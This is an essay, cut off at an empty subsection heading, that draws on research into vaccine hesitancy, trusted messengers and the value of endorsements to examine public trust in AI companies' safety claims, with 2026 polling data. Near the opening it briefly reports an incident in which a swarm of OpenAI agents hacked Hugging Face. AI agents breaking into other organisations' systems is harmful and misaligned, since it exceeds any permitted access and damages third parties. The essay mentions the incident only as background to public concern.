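# What vaccination campaigns teach about public trust in AI safety claims

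## Safety claims, vaccination and where public trust stands

Few parents who vaccinate a child have read the trial that tested the vaccine, and fewer could judge it. They would need the trial's data, some training in statistics and a way of knowing that nobody had left out the bad outcomes. People who hear an artificial intelligence (AI) company say that its newest model is safe to release are in a similar position, except that the model, the tests and the results may all be inside the company. In both cases, people mostly decide whom to believe. Health services have worked on this problem since the English physician Edward Jenner introduced vaccination against smallpox in 1796, and they have a long record of successes and mistakes. The public debate over advanced AI has hardly any record yet, so vaccination is a reasonable place to look for lessons, as long as the differences between the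 two are taken into account.

An AI safety claim is a statement that an AI system is dangerous in some respect, or that a safeguard against the danger works. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that this incident and others like it fed fears of something far worse. The statement that such agents could cause a catastrophe is a danger claim. On 29 September President Donald Trump announced that AI executives had agreed to voluntary measures, including stricter internal controls and safety assessments by third parties. A company's statement that its controls will stop its agents from breaking into other people's systems is a safeguard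 claim. Four days before Trump's announcement, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026) asked the British public about a similar claim, whether AI companies could control their models and keep hackers from using them to get at confidential data.

A measles vaccination campaign needs people to believe both that the disease is dangerous and that the vaccine prevents it safely, which are separate claims.

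A person or organization often acts as an intermediary between the maker of a claim and the community that hears it, by vouching for the claim, disputing it or staying silent. An intermediary that vouches for a claim stakes its own reputation on it, and people believe it partly because it has something to lose by being wrong. For vaccines the intermediary is usually a family doctor, who has more influence than anyone else on the decision to vaccinate, according to Science News' *Vaccine hesitancy is nothing new. Here's the damage it's done over centuries*. AI has no established intermediary yet. The third-party assessors in the White House agreement would be intermediaries, and so would a union or church that advised its members on how to interpret the assessors' findings.

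### Uptake, hesitancy and the three Cs

Uptake is the share of people offered a vaccine who take it, a behaviour that a health service can count. Vaccine hesitancy is harder to define. A working group set up in 2012 by the World Health Organization's expert advisers on immunization defined it in a 2014 report as "delay in acceptance or refusal of vaccination despite availability of vaccination services". By this definition, an unvaccinated family with no clinic within reach is not hesitant.

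In *Vaccine Hesitancy in the Industrialized North*, the philosopher Maya Goldenberg (2021) instead treats hesitancy as an attitude of ambivalence, distinct from the behaviour of refusal. The choice of definition changes the size of the problem roughly tenfold. Surveys found that 20 to 40 percent of American parents with small children had some uncertainty about vaccines, depending on how much ambivalence the researchers counted, while only 2 to 3 percent refused childhood vaccines. Under the working group's definition, many of the uncertain parents are not hesitant, because they vaccinate on schedule. It is clearer to call them doubters and keep "hesitancy" for people who delay or refuse.

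The working group sorted the influences on hesitancy into "three Cs": complacency, convenience and confidence.

Complacency means people see little risk in a disease or little value in its vaccine. Most Americans took up Jenner's smallpox vaccine, and outbreaks fell steeply. With fewer outbreaks to fear, vaccination rates dropped, and smallpox returned in the 1870s.

Convenience covers cost, distance and availability. A parent with no regular doctor can fall behind on the schedule without objecting to it. This partly conflicts with the definition, which excludes people who lack access, though a clinic that opens only in working hours presumably falls somewhere between access and no access. Researchers can easily mistake inconvenience for doubt. Goldenberg points out that when a 2011 study asked parents whether they followed an "alternative" vaccine schedule, some may have said yes simply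 because they were behind.

Vaccine confidence means trusting the vaccine, the people and services that deliver it, and the motives of the policymakers who choose it. In small focus groups in Atlanta, 53 Black mothers spoke of fearing adverse reactions and distrusting medical professionals. They also wanted to know what was in the vaccines and why the state required them for school.

Of the three, only confidence is a matter of trust, and a well-chosen messenger can do little about practical barriers such as a clinic's opening hours. High uptake does not prove high confidence. A 2010 national telephone survey found that Hispanic parents worried more than other groups about serious side effects, yet were more likely to follow their doctor's advice and less likely ever to have refused a vaccine. Goldenberg takes this to suggest that people without money or social standing may comply because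 they feel they have little choice. If so, a programme could have high uptake even though many participants did not believe what they had been told.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude towards a person or body, and trustworthiness is the quality of deserving it. People may distrust a company with sound safeguards, or be charmed by an executive into trusting safeguards that do not work. A campaign that only raises trust does not make the company more trustworthy. The sensible target is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well the evidence supports a claim. Sometimes that means less trust than people now have.

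Pollsters ask about both trustworthiness and trust. On 13 November 2026 an American poll, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), asked people to rate the leaders of major AI companies. In September, Quinnipiac University had asked people how much they trusted such leaders. YouGov's question is about the leaders' character, while Quinnipiac's is about the respondent's own attitude. A respondent might think an executive fairly honest and still not want to rely on that executive's word about a dangerous technology. Neither question can establish whether the leaders deserve trust, because polls record opinions, which may be wrong.

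### AI companies in autumn 2026

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 percent of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Three percent had a lot of trust, 21 percent had some, 29 percent had "not so much", and 45 percent had none at all. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, and published the results on 30 September.

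In the same poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Fifty-two percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed.

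That 86 percent is partly a mandate for outside checking, but the question mentioned only one downside, slower development, and didn't specify who would write the standards or test against them. In the same survey, 69 percent agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China in AI, but respondents were not asked which of the two they would give up if they had to choose.

The interviews followed a summer of security incidents and loud warnings about rogue agents, which may have made the answers more negative. The news probably did not cause the pessimism, though, since the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed since Quinnipiac's poll in March. The interviews also ended two days before the White House agreement, so they cannot show whether voluntary assessments reassured anyone.

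Other surveys of trust in somewhat different groups had similar results. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33 percent of American adults in a November Pew Research Center survey had confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests, the lowest share for any group in the survey. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), produced with Bentley University, reports that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses in general "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but still above the 2023 and 2024 levels. Trust fell most among adults under 30, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent in one year.

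Question wording can change these results substantially. Quinnipiac found 53 percent expecting more harm than good from AI and 34 percent expecting more good than harm. Gallup also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of each, and 52 percent chose that answer, while 39 percent chose more harm and 9 percent more good. The two polls differ in other ways, and Quinnipiac asked specifically about people's day-to-day lives, but the middle option must account for much of the gap. Answers to the trust questions were more consistent, with between a quarter and a third of Americans expressing trust or confidence across three polling organisations and three descriptions of who is to be trusted.

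Most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, but most also doubt its ability to regulate the technology. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, conducted from 24 to 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 points. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast". Yet about 4 in 10 trusted neither the Democrats nor the Republicans to handle the issue, and only about half of those who identify with a party thought their own party would handle it better. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that, in a Pew study from earlier in the year, 59 percent had little or no confidence that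 American companies could develop AI responsibly, and 67 percent had little or none that the government could regulate it.

The best hint about whom Americans would trust on AI safety comes from a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. When asked who should determine how such systems develop, respondents put international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations in the top three places, and the companies fourth. The ranking is suggestive at most, because a campaign group chose the questions, and choosing who should make decisions is different from choosing whose safety claims to believe. It fits with the support for independent standards in the Quinnipiac poll, but less well with Pew's finding, since people seem to want regulators in charge while doubting that regulators are up to it.

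Public dislike of AI companies does not fully carry over to AI itself. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), based on a survey from 1 to 5 October, found that 46 percent viewed AI favourably and 45 percent unfavourably, compared with 42 and 51 percent a month before. More people used AI weekly than liked it. Laughlin's *AI Trust Report 2026*, from the consumer research firm Morning Consult, found the same split over a longer period: trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then softened, while use kept rising. As with the worried parents who vaccinate anyway, people's behaviour is a poor guide to their beliefs. Someone may use a chatbot every day because an employer expects it, or because it is handy, without believing any of the company's statements about catastrophic risk.

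British opinion is not much warmer. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons "aren't fans of AI giants". Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 British adults in June 2026 for King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. Of those surveyed, 52 percent thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 48 percent in October 2023, and 42 percent deliberately limited their use of it. Seventy percent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to, whereas a parent who does not believe the doctor can usually refuse a vaccine.

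### Confidence in vaccines

Vaccines start with much more public trust than AI, at least in the surveys from before the COVID-19 pandemic that Goldenberg collects. In Canada, a 2017 survey classed roughly a quarter of parents with young children as vaccine hesitant, using a loose definition that includes doubters. France had the highest rate of doubt in the world in the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey published in 2019, and even there one in three people thought vaccines were unsafe. Bangladesh and Rwanda reported the highest confidence, with Ethiopia and India close behind.

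The French vaccine figure of one in three is not directly comparable with the 74 percent who have little or no trust in AI leaders, because the French question concerned a product and the Quinnipiac question concerned the people who run an industry. A closer match is a December 2025 YouGov survey that asked Americans about AI itself, in which 41 percent expressed distrust and only 5 percent trusted it "a lot". That level of distrust is much closer to the French figure, though the countries, years and questions still differ. The vaccine figures also predate the pandemic and the fights over COVID-19 vaccines, so they are better evidence of how doubt is distributed than of how much there is today.

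Vaccine doubt is unevenly distributed. In a nationally representative American survey from 2006, 40 percent of Black parents and 32 percent of Hispanic parents rated their concern about vaccines at the top of a five-point scale, compared with 15 percent of white parents. Goldenberg thinks that doubt is often portrayed as a habit of the rich and well educated largely because researchers studied mostly white families and because privileged doubters can speak out at less risk to themselves. A national average can therefore hide communities where most people doubt official claims, sometimes a few streets away from communities where hardly anyone does. The choice of intermediary matters most in the communities where doubt is common.

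Even an accurate survey of attitudes is an uncertain guide to behavior. Early in 2021, 69 percent of American adults said they had received or would get a COVID-19 vaccine, up from 60 percent the previous November. Goldenberg cautioned at the time that such answers do not necessarily predict what people will do.

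## How an intermediary's word makes a claim believable

Suppose an AI developer announces that a new safeguard stops its model from helping anyone break into a computer network. A body the public has heard of, perhaps a university laboratory, may then examine the claim, whether by spending weeks trying to get around the safeguard or by reading the developer's summary. The laboratory may endorse the claim, dispute it or say nothing. Members of the public then have to judge both the safeguard and the laboratory, and they usually know more about the laboratory.

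Listeners see less of the intermediary's examination than of any other step, but every later step depends on it. A laboratory that endorses a safeguard without examining it would endorse a broken one as readily as a sound one, so its endorsement is no evidence about the safeguard, however honest its staff are. Silence is harder to interpret, because the laboratory may never have looked, or it may have found a flaw and preferred not to quarrel with the developer.

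### Knowledge and shared interests

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out when it makes sense to believe a speaker one cannot check. The book is about voters, who often know little about what they vote on, but its model applies to any listener. *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) sets out the mathematics. A listener chooses between two options, and a speaker, who may be lying, tells her that the first is better or worse than the second. She assigns probabilities to which option is better for her, whether the speaker's interests match hers, and whether the speaker knows the answer.

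If the speaker's words carry information and have their usual meaning, the speaker and listener can settle into only one pattern. A speaker who knows the answer tells the truth if he shares the listener's interests and lies if his interests conflict with hers, and she acts on what he says. For this to happen, she must think that he more likely than not shares her interests and that there is at least some chance he knows the answer.

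The one-half threshold is easiest to understand when the listener is sure that the speaker knows which option is better. A speaker who recommends the first option then either shares her interests and is telling the truth, or has opposing interests and is lying. If she thinks these equally likely, the recommendation gives her no reason to change her mind. If she puts the chance of shared interests at 0.8, the recommendation multiplies the odds that the first option is better by four (0.8 divided by 0.2), which would raise a probability of 0.60 to 0.86.

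Whether a probability of 0.86 that a safeguard works is high enough to act on depends on the stakes. Someone who would lose nine times as much by relying on a broken safeguard as she would gain by relying on a working one should require a probability above 0.90.

In this model, the listener's perceptions of the speaker determine whether she is persuaded, and those perceptions can be mistaken. Lupia therefore separates persuasion from competent choice, which he defines as choosing what one would have chosen with more information. A fraud who seems knowledgeable and friendly persuades as well as an honest expert does. Unless the listener already knows a good deal, she chooses competently only if she is right about the speaker.

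Outside forces can make up for what a listener does not know about a speaker's character. Lupia and McCubbins consider three: penalties for lying, a chance that someone will verify the statement, and a visible sacrifice the speaker must make to speak. Jurors believe witnesses they have never met partly because cross-examination may expose a lie and the law punishes perjury.

Lupia and McCubbins tested this in the laboratory. A subject heard an adviser say "heads" or "tails" before predicting a coin toss, and earned a dollar for each correct prediction. Hidden die rolls determined what the adviser knew and whether he stood to gain from her success. In some rounds the experimenters added a fine for lying or a chance of verification. Lupia concludes that people can choose competently without the details in a range of such set-ups. But the subjects knew the rules, including the size of the fine,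 whereas members of the public seldom know what an assessor stands to lose by being wrong.

Cheryl Boudreau, a political scientist at the University of California, Davis, and a co-author ran similar experiments in which jurors listened to competing experts. Game theory predicted that competition alone would not make the experts honest, but competition led them to tell the truth often enough that the jurors made better decisions. The jurors did better still when the experts faced fines for lying or a threat of verification, or could exchange reasons. According to *When Does Expert Testimony Improve Jurors' Decisions?*, these additions closed the gap between unsophisticated and sophisticated subjects, and small fines and slim chances of verification could work as well as large ones within the range tested. If that carries over to real assessors, occasional spot checks might help a lot.

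Outside the laboratory, Lupia and McCubbins surveyed 1,464 people about whether spending money on building prisons was a good idea. A fifth of them heard no endorsement. The rest heard that one of two talk-show hosts, the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed the spending. Respondents also said how much they thought the host knew about the subject and how often they agreed with him. Lupia interprets the results to mean that persuasion basically depends on these two perceptions, and that a shared ideology persuades people only through them. So to persuade its members about AI, a church or union would need them to believe that it knew something about AI, in addition to being theirs.

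### How far an endorsement should move a listener

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an endorsement should change a listener's belief. The answer depends on the share of true claims that the intermediary endorses and the share of false ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks there is a 0.60 chance that a safeguard works, and that an independent intermediary endorses 90 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, 600 would be true and 400 false. The intermediary would endorse 540 of the true claims and 80 of the false ones. Since 540 of its 620 endorsements would be right, an endorsement should raise the listener's belief to 0.87. The intermediary would refuse to endorse 60 true claims and 320 false ones, so a refusal should lower her belief to 0.16.

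Suppose instead that the developer pays the intermediary, which now endorses 95 percent of true claims and 80 percent of false ones. The same arithmetic gives the paid rows of this table.

| What the listener hears | Her belief that the safeguard works |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 |
| An independent intermediary endorses | 0.87 |
| An independent intermediary refuses | 0.16 |
| A paid intermediary endorses | 0.64 |
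| A paid intermediary refuses | 0.27 |
| An intermediary endorses that is equally likely to be either kind | 0.74 |
| Two independent intermediaries endorse after separate examinations | 0.97 |
| One independent intermediary endorses and another refuses | 0.46 |

Most of the paid intermediary's endorsements are correct because most of the claims were already true. Its endorsement is weak evidence, since it would probably have endorsed a broken safeguard too. At these rates, its refusals are also weaker evidence than an independent intermediary's, even though refusing goes against its interest. It turns down only 110 claims in 1,000, and 30 of those are true.

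A listener who does not know which kind of intermediary she is dealing with should put her confidence in the claim slightly below 0.76, the average of 0.87 and 0.64. Paid intermediaries endorse more often, so after hearing an endorsement she should think it 59 percent likely that the developer is paying. The larger danger is that she mistakes a paid intermediary for an independent one and ends up at 0.87 when the evidence supports only 0.64. Vaccination has had real cases of hidden payment.

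The same calculation applies to silence. Suppose an independent intermediary checks only half of the claims developers submit and says nothing when it finds fault. It would then be silent about 55 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false ones, so a listener who hears nothing should lower her confidence in the claim from 0.60 to 0.48. Silence would be much stronger evidence against the claim if she knew the intermediary had checked it.

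The example also shows that higher stakes can require more endorsements. The listener who needs more than 0.90 confidence before she relies on the safeguard should not act on one independent endorsement, but two would be enough.

### Choosing between experts

Real listeners do not know the rates and have to estimate them from whatever they can find out about the intermediary, often while another expert is contradicting it. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks whether a lay person can have good grounds for believing one expert over another. John Hardwig, also a philosopher, had argued earlier that a lay person's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman answers that she may still have reasons of her own for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. He considers five places she might find them: the experts' arguments, the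 agreement of other experts, assessments by people who judge expertise (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to lay people, who can rarely tell whether the technical premises are true. They can sometimes see that one expert answers every objection while the other repeatedly leaves objections unanswered, and Goldman accepts this as a sign of greater expertise. He warns that quickness and polish are much weaker signs, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too.

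Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The gap is similar to the one in the example above, where the paid intermediary refuses 11 percent of claims and the independent one 38 percent. It does not prove that the company-funded reports were wrong, because companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. But a lay person who knows only who paid has good reason to give a favourable company-funded report less weight. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for her to detect, since the other experts she might consult have it too.

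Goldman thinks that agreement among experts, the obvious thing for a lay person to go by, often misleads. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A listener who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing a thousand followers. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to prove that, once the listener has heard the first expert, a second expert's agreement adds support only if it would be more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. In the example, two independent examinations raise belief to 0.97, but belief stays at 0.87 if the second body merely repeats the first. If the second body copies the first half the time and otherwise judges for itself, belief reaches 0.91.

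A second expert can be worth hearing without redoing the first one's work. Goldman accepts an expert who goes through the first one's reasoning, looks for objections the first never considered, and agrees only after answering them. For AI safeguards, ten organisations that signed a statement after reading the same press release would add almost nothing, but an assessor who looked for flaws in an earlier assessor's report would add something even without running new tests.

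In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Copying can be informative, for example, when a hospital adopts another body's verdict only after checking that body's record, because the hospital is then vouching for the record. This would add nothing in the worked example, where the listener already knows the first body's rates, but a real listener does not, and the hospital's choice may be some of the best evidence she has about them. So Goldman's result is safest where followers did not choose their leader for his accuracy.

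Goldman thinks the best evidence for trusting an expert may be a track record. He argues that lay people can sometimes judge one, even if they could not judge the expert's claims when they were made, because some questions become easier with time. In 2000, few people could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to look up and see. Likewise, a car owner who could not have diagnosed a fault can tell that the engine now runs. Experts whose records the public can check may then vouch for others, such as the people they train.

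This method works poorly for AI safeguards. If an assessor has endorsed ten safeguards that nobody has yet seriously attacked, that record shows very little about the assessor's judgement. Goldman doesn't claim that lay people can always tell which experts to trust, and he calls his conclusion a cause for "neither elation nor gloom". Some philosophers want to abandon the problem of how lay people should judge experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* grants that lay people have little hope of settling the technical question themselves, given the experts' training, but also questions whether they can rate the experts instead.

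### Canvassers in Monrovia

Liberia's government had almost no credibility when Ebola reached the capital, Monrovia, in 2014. In a survey that December, 38 percent of residents recalled believing in July that the disease was a lie the government told to get money from donors. The Ministry of Health first sent its own staff door to door, and they met disbelief and violence. The government then trained local volunteers for a day or two and had them canvass their own neighbourhoods. *Building Credibility and Cooperation in Low-Trust Settings* (Tsai, Morse and Blair, 2020) examines whether these volunteers made a difference.

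The study was observational, though it is sometimes taken for a field experiment. Canvassers tried to reach every household but missed many, which let the researchers compare people in the same community who did and did not report a visit. They surveyed 1,188 adults in 78 randomly chosen communities, and about 40 percent reported a visit from government health workers in the previous five months.

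People who reported a visit were nine percentage points more likely to trust the Ministry of Health, in a city where only 27 percent did. Their support for the unpopular control measures was 15 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, and their support for one of those measures, burial by government workers, was 26 points higher. They were also ten percentage points less likely to say they had broken the ban on public gatherings in the past two weeks, which 23 percent of the sample reported doing. Visits made no detectable difference to whether people broke the curfew or thought the ministry could provide good care.

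Because the visits were not randomly assigned, the canvassers might have reached people who were already more trusting. Visited and unvisited people were similar in education, income and past voting, although women were about ten points less likely to report a visit. The researchers also phoned 610 respondents again in March 2015. People who had been more trusting in December were no more likely to have had a visit since. Trust in the ministry had risen by about ten points more among people with a new visit than among the others, though in this smaller sample the estimate was only marginally significant. In the first survey, visited people were also eight points less likely to think the ministry corrupt, but the second survey did not find this difference again. The evidence that the visits changed minds is fairly strong for an observational study, but it relies on people's own reports of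 the visits and of their behaviour.

The evidence on why the visits worked is weaker. Tsai and colleagues think they worked because residents could hold the canvassers to account, based on about 80 interviews, mostly with people who had been involved in the campaign. Only 30 percent of visited residents had known the canvassers beforehand, so prior acquaintance cannot fully explain the effect. Some canvassers described showing residents where they lived, and one wrote his phone number on walls around the community. Another, whom neighbours accused of selling them to the government, pointed out that he was still wearing slippers, as a sign that he had not profited. In MIT Political Science's *How door-to-door canvassing slowed an epidemic*, Tsai compares the volunteers to "guarantors for a loan". In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, the canvassers had created a penalty for lying and made verification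 easier. But the survey did not compare accountable canvassers with unaccountable ones, and people who worked on a successful campaign may misjudge why it succeeded.

Visited residents were also nine points more likely to agree that they would do what the government told them even if they disagreed. This is obedience, which a worse government would have welcomed just as much. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always good for citizens of such states to be persuaded by them. The Ebola messages were true, and if they had been false, neighbours who could see people falling ill would soon have found out. A canvasser who vouched for a claim that nobody could check for ten years would have risked much less by giving out his address.

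Tsai and colleagues suspect that traditional leaders would have been better at commanding obedience but worse at persuading. Many people think such leaders want to protect their own power, which makes it easy to believe that the government has bought them.

### Leaders whom congregations choose

The Dutch government hoped that religious leaders would persuade their members to accept vaccination. About 250,000 Dutch people belong to orthodox Protestant denominations, some of which refuse vaccination because they believe it interferes with divine providence. Vaccination coverage is about 95 percent nationally but below 25 percent in the strictest denominations. A measles epidemic that began among orthodox Protestants in 1999 caused more than 3,000 reported cases and three deaths. After a polio epidemic in 1992, a committee appointed by the health minister invited the main leaders to talks,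 but only two denominations accepted. The National Council for Public Health still advised the minister to keep trying because it expected members to follow once their leaders were convinced.

For *The role of religious leaders in promoting acceptance of vaccination*, Ruijs, Hautvast and colleagues (2013) interviewed seven pastors, three elders and two deacons. Three of the twelve accepted vaccination and had vaccinated their own children, but did not bring up the subject because nearly everyone in their congregations already agreed. Five, all elders or deacons in the strictest denominations, preached against vaccination. The other four told members to make a deliberate choice of their own, but all four had religious objections and shared them when asked. One of them told parents that his family had never dared to vaccinate and that the Lord had always taken care of them.

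None of the twelve church leaders would promote vaccination on behalf of the authorities, though most would talk to officials during an epidemic. They were chosen for their range of views, so their answers cannot show how common each position is. The more useful finding is that local congregations choose their own pastors and elders, so they tend to pick people who already agree with them, and a church council can dismiss a leader who changes position on an important issue.

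These leaders are accountable to their listeners, as the Monrovia canvassers were. But a canvasser risked punishment if his message turned out to be false, whereas a Dutch elder risks his position if he departs from doctrine. His verdict is therefore almost no evidence of whether the vaccine is safe, because he would have given the same one either way. He also differs from Goldman's guru, whose followers copy him, in that he largely reflects his followers' views.

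Members may also not rely much on their leaders when deciding about vaccination. In an earlier study by Ruijs and others, orthodox Protestant parents said they had not consulted their church leaders about the decision. One older pastor had always let people know that his own family was vaccinated, but he could not say that anyone had reasoned, "Oh, the pastor does it, so we should, too".

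## What trials of trusted messengers found

The older Dutch pastor had his congregation's trust, but as far as he knew it had not led anyone to vaccinate. Vaccination programmes usually count on trust in a messenger to persuade people. Researchers have studied this with surveys of whom people trust, and with trials in which they send a messenger to randomly chosen people or places and compare them with the rest. A survey can show that nearly everyone trusts their doctor without showing that the doctor's advice changes anybody's decision. Trials come closer to showing that, although many measure only whether people say they intend to take the vaccine.

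### Whom people say they trust

Doctors are usually the most trusted messengers. *COVID-19 Vaccination Messengers, Communication Channels, and Messages Trusted Among Black Communities* (Rabin and Kohler, 2023) reviewed 22 American studies from 2021 and 2022, 18 of which dealt with messengers. Personal physicians were named as trusted in 12 of the 18, friends, family and neighbours in 9, church leaders in 7, and state or local officials in 6. Scientists and public health experts were named in 3, and federal health agencies in 1.

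The review gives each study equal weight, so interviews with 18 people connected with a Boston church count as much as a national survey of 7,737 adults. Only five of the 22 studies had exclusively Black participants. Some participants wanted to see celebrities take the vaccine, but others said it would not sway them.

Only two of the 22 studies tracked whether people got vaccinated, and neither isolates the doctor's influence. Three paediatric practices in Cincinnati offered the COVID-19 vaccine to patients and their households during routine visits, and more than 70 percent of those eligible completed two doses. However, the study had no comparison group, and the families were already at the clinic. In a randomised trial of 8,287 unvaccinated Black and Latino patients aged 65 or over in northern California, messages and postcards from the patients' own doctors raised vaccination compared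 with usual care. But the usual-care group received no outreach, so reminders from someone else might have worked as well.

*Community perceptions of vaccine advocacy for children under five in rural Guatemala* (Williams, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 150 parents, 50 religious leaders and 50 other community leaders in a rural lowland area. Seventy-two percent of the parents trusted doctors "a lot" for advice on childhood vaccines, compared with 62 percent for nurses, 49 percent for religious leaders, 48 percent for teachers and 28 percent for politicians. Traditional healers came last. The researchers recruited the parents at a clinic where they had brought a child, which probably raised the figures for doctors and nurses, since parents who distrust clinics are less likely to take a child to one.

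About one in seven of the leaders scored as a doubter on the survey's attitude scale, about the same share as among the parents, and 31 of the 100 leaders thought children get more shots than are good for them. A campaign that recruits leaders without checking their views will therefore recruit some doubters. Eighty-five percent of the leaders felt responsible for speaking about vaccines, but only 47 percent had done so in the past year.

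### Local leaders and neighbours

The trial most relevant to community leaders took place in Cross River State in southern Nigeria. In this cluster-randomised trial, *Effects of engaging communities in decision-making and action*, Oyo-Ita, Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned four local government areas to a training programme and four to continue as usual. In each programme area, they trained 23 village heads, clan heads and religious leaders in vaccination, leadership and communication, over eight sessions in 18 months. The leaders then spoke about vaccines at community meetings and at worship. Interviewers collected data on roughly 2,600 children under two before the training and 2,550 at the end.

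The main outcome was the share of children who had received every vaccine due at their age. It rose from 46 to 52 percent in the programme areas and from 48 to 55 percent in the others, so the programme made no visible difference. The odds ratio was 0.95, where 1 means no effect. The p-value was 0.69, meaning that if the programme did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 69 percent of the time. The upper end of the confidence interval is 1.21, which at these levels would be a gain of about five percentage points. A modest benefit is still possible, but the ten-point gain that the researchers designed the trial to detect is very unlikely.

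Other outcomes did change. The share of children with no vaccines fell from 7 to 0.4 percent in the programme areas and stayed at 10 percent in the comparison areas. The share who got the measles vaccine on time rose from 19 to 41 percent, while it stayed at 24 percent in the comparison areas. Children who had started the pentavalent vaccine, a three-dose course against five diseases, were also more likely to finish it.

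Oyo-Ita and colleagues suspect that clinic schedules limited the main outcome, since most clinics vaccinated only once a month. A child's first vaccine takes one trip, but staying up to date takes a trip at each due age, and a family that misses a session waits weeks for the next. This is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain why the timing of individual vaccines improved. Some of that improvement may come from better record-keeping. Interviewers saw vaccination cards for about 70 percent of children at the start, and by the end this had risen to 90 percent only in the programme areas. For children without a card, interviewers relied on the parent's memory.

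Besides training leaders, the programme taught health workers to keep a register of children who had missed doses, and nine dormant local health committees began meeting again. Either change could have brought in unvaccinated children even if no chief or pastor had persuaded anyone. The trial is decent evidence that the whole programme reached families whom vaccination had missed, but much weaker evidence about how much the leaders' persuasion contributed.

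Later Nigerian research has not settled the matter. *Health communication strategies to address parental vaccine hesitancy regarding childhood vaccination* (Ike, Jidong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 studies and recommended working through trusted religious and traditional leaders, but much of the evidence came from surveys and interviews. In one of the studies, 193 people knew more after hearing a vaccination message tailored to their culture, but they were no more willing to vaccinate. There is somewhat firmer support for local mobilisation. Williams and colleagues mention a randomised trial in Pakistan in which it produced a 10 percent difference in polio vaccination compared with usual care.

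In Haryana, in northern India, the great majority of parents considered vaccines helpful. Vaccines were free, and nurses held a session in almost every village every month. About 86 percent of young children had received at least three vaccines, but parents reported that only 39 percent had received the measles vaccine, the last in the series. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues worked with the state government to find out what would get families to finish the series (*Selecting the Most Effective Nudge*, 2021).

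In some of the 915 villages, the researchers asked 17 randomly chosen households to name people who were good at relaying information, people whose advice on health or farming others trusted, or people who were both, depending on the village. They recruited the six people named most often as "ambassadors". In other villages, they picked six residents at random. Each ambassador received a text message and a voice call every month to pass on to friends. The researchers also randomised text reminders to parents and small payments of phone credit for each vaccine. With five payment options, three reminder options and five ambassador options, there were 75 combinations.

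The trial used nurses' tablet records to count measles vaccinations per village per month. Villages without ambassadors recorded 7.32, and villages whose ambassadors were good at relaying information recorded 1.89 more, a gain of 26 percent. Higher payments that rose with each vaccine produced a similar gain but cost much more. Ambassadors chosen because they were trusted made no detectable difference (p = 0.63), and neither did randomly chosen ones.

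The results don't quite support the conclusion that talkative people are better messengers than trusted ones. The gain from good relayers is only just statistically significant by the usual test (p = 0.04). Villagers whom their neighbours considered both trusted and good at relaying had no detectable effect (p = 0.92), which is hard to explain if relaying is what matters. Trusted villagers also did well when combined with text reminders and the higher rising payments, a combination associated with 44 percent more vaccinations.

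The best combination was rising payments, reminders and ambassadors who were good at passing on information. Its estimated gain was also 44 percent, after correcting for the fact that the best-looking of many options usually looks better than it is. The uncertainty range runs from almost no gain to about 85 percent. Banerjee and colleagues think ambassadors work better when they have something definite to tell people, such as that a payment is available. That seems right, and it makes these ambassadors different from the Monrovia canvassers. The ambassadors mostly passed on reminders and news, and few of their neighbours had doubts that a trusted person's word could remove.

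### Doctors, lay speakers and politicians

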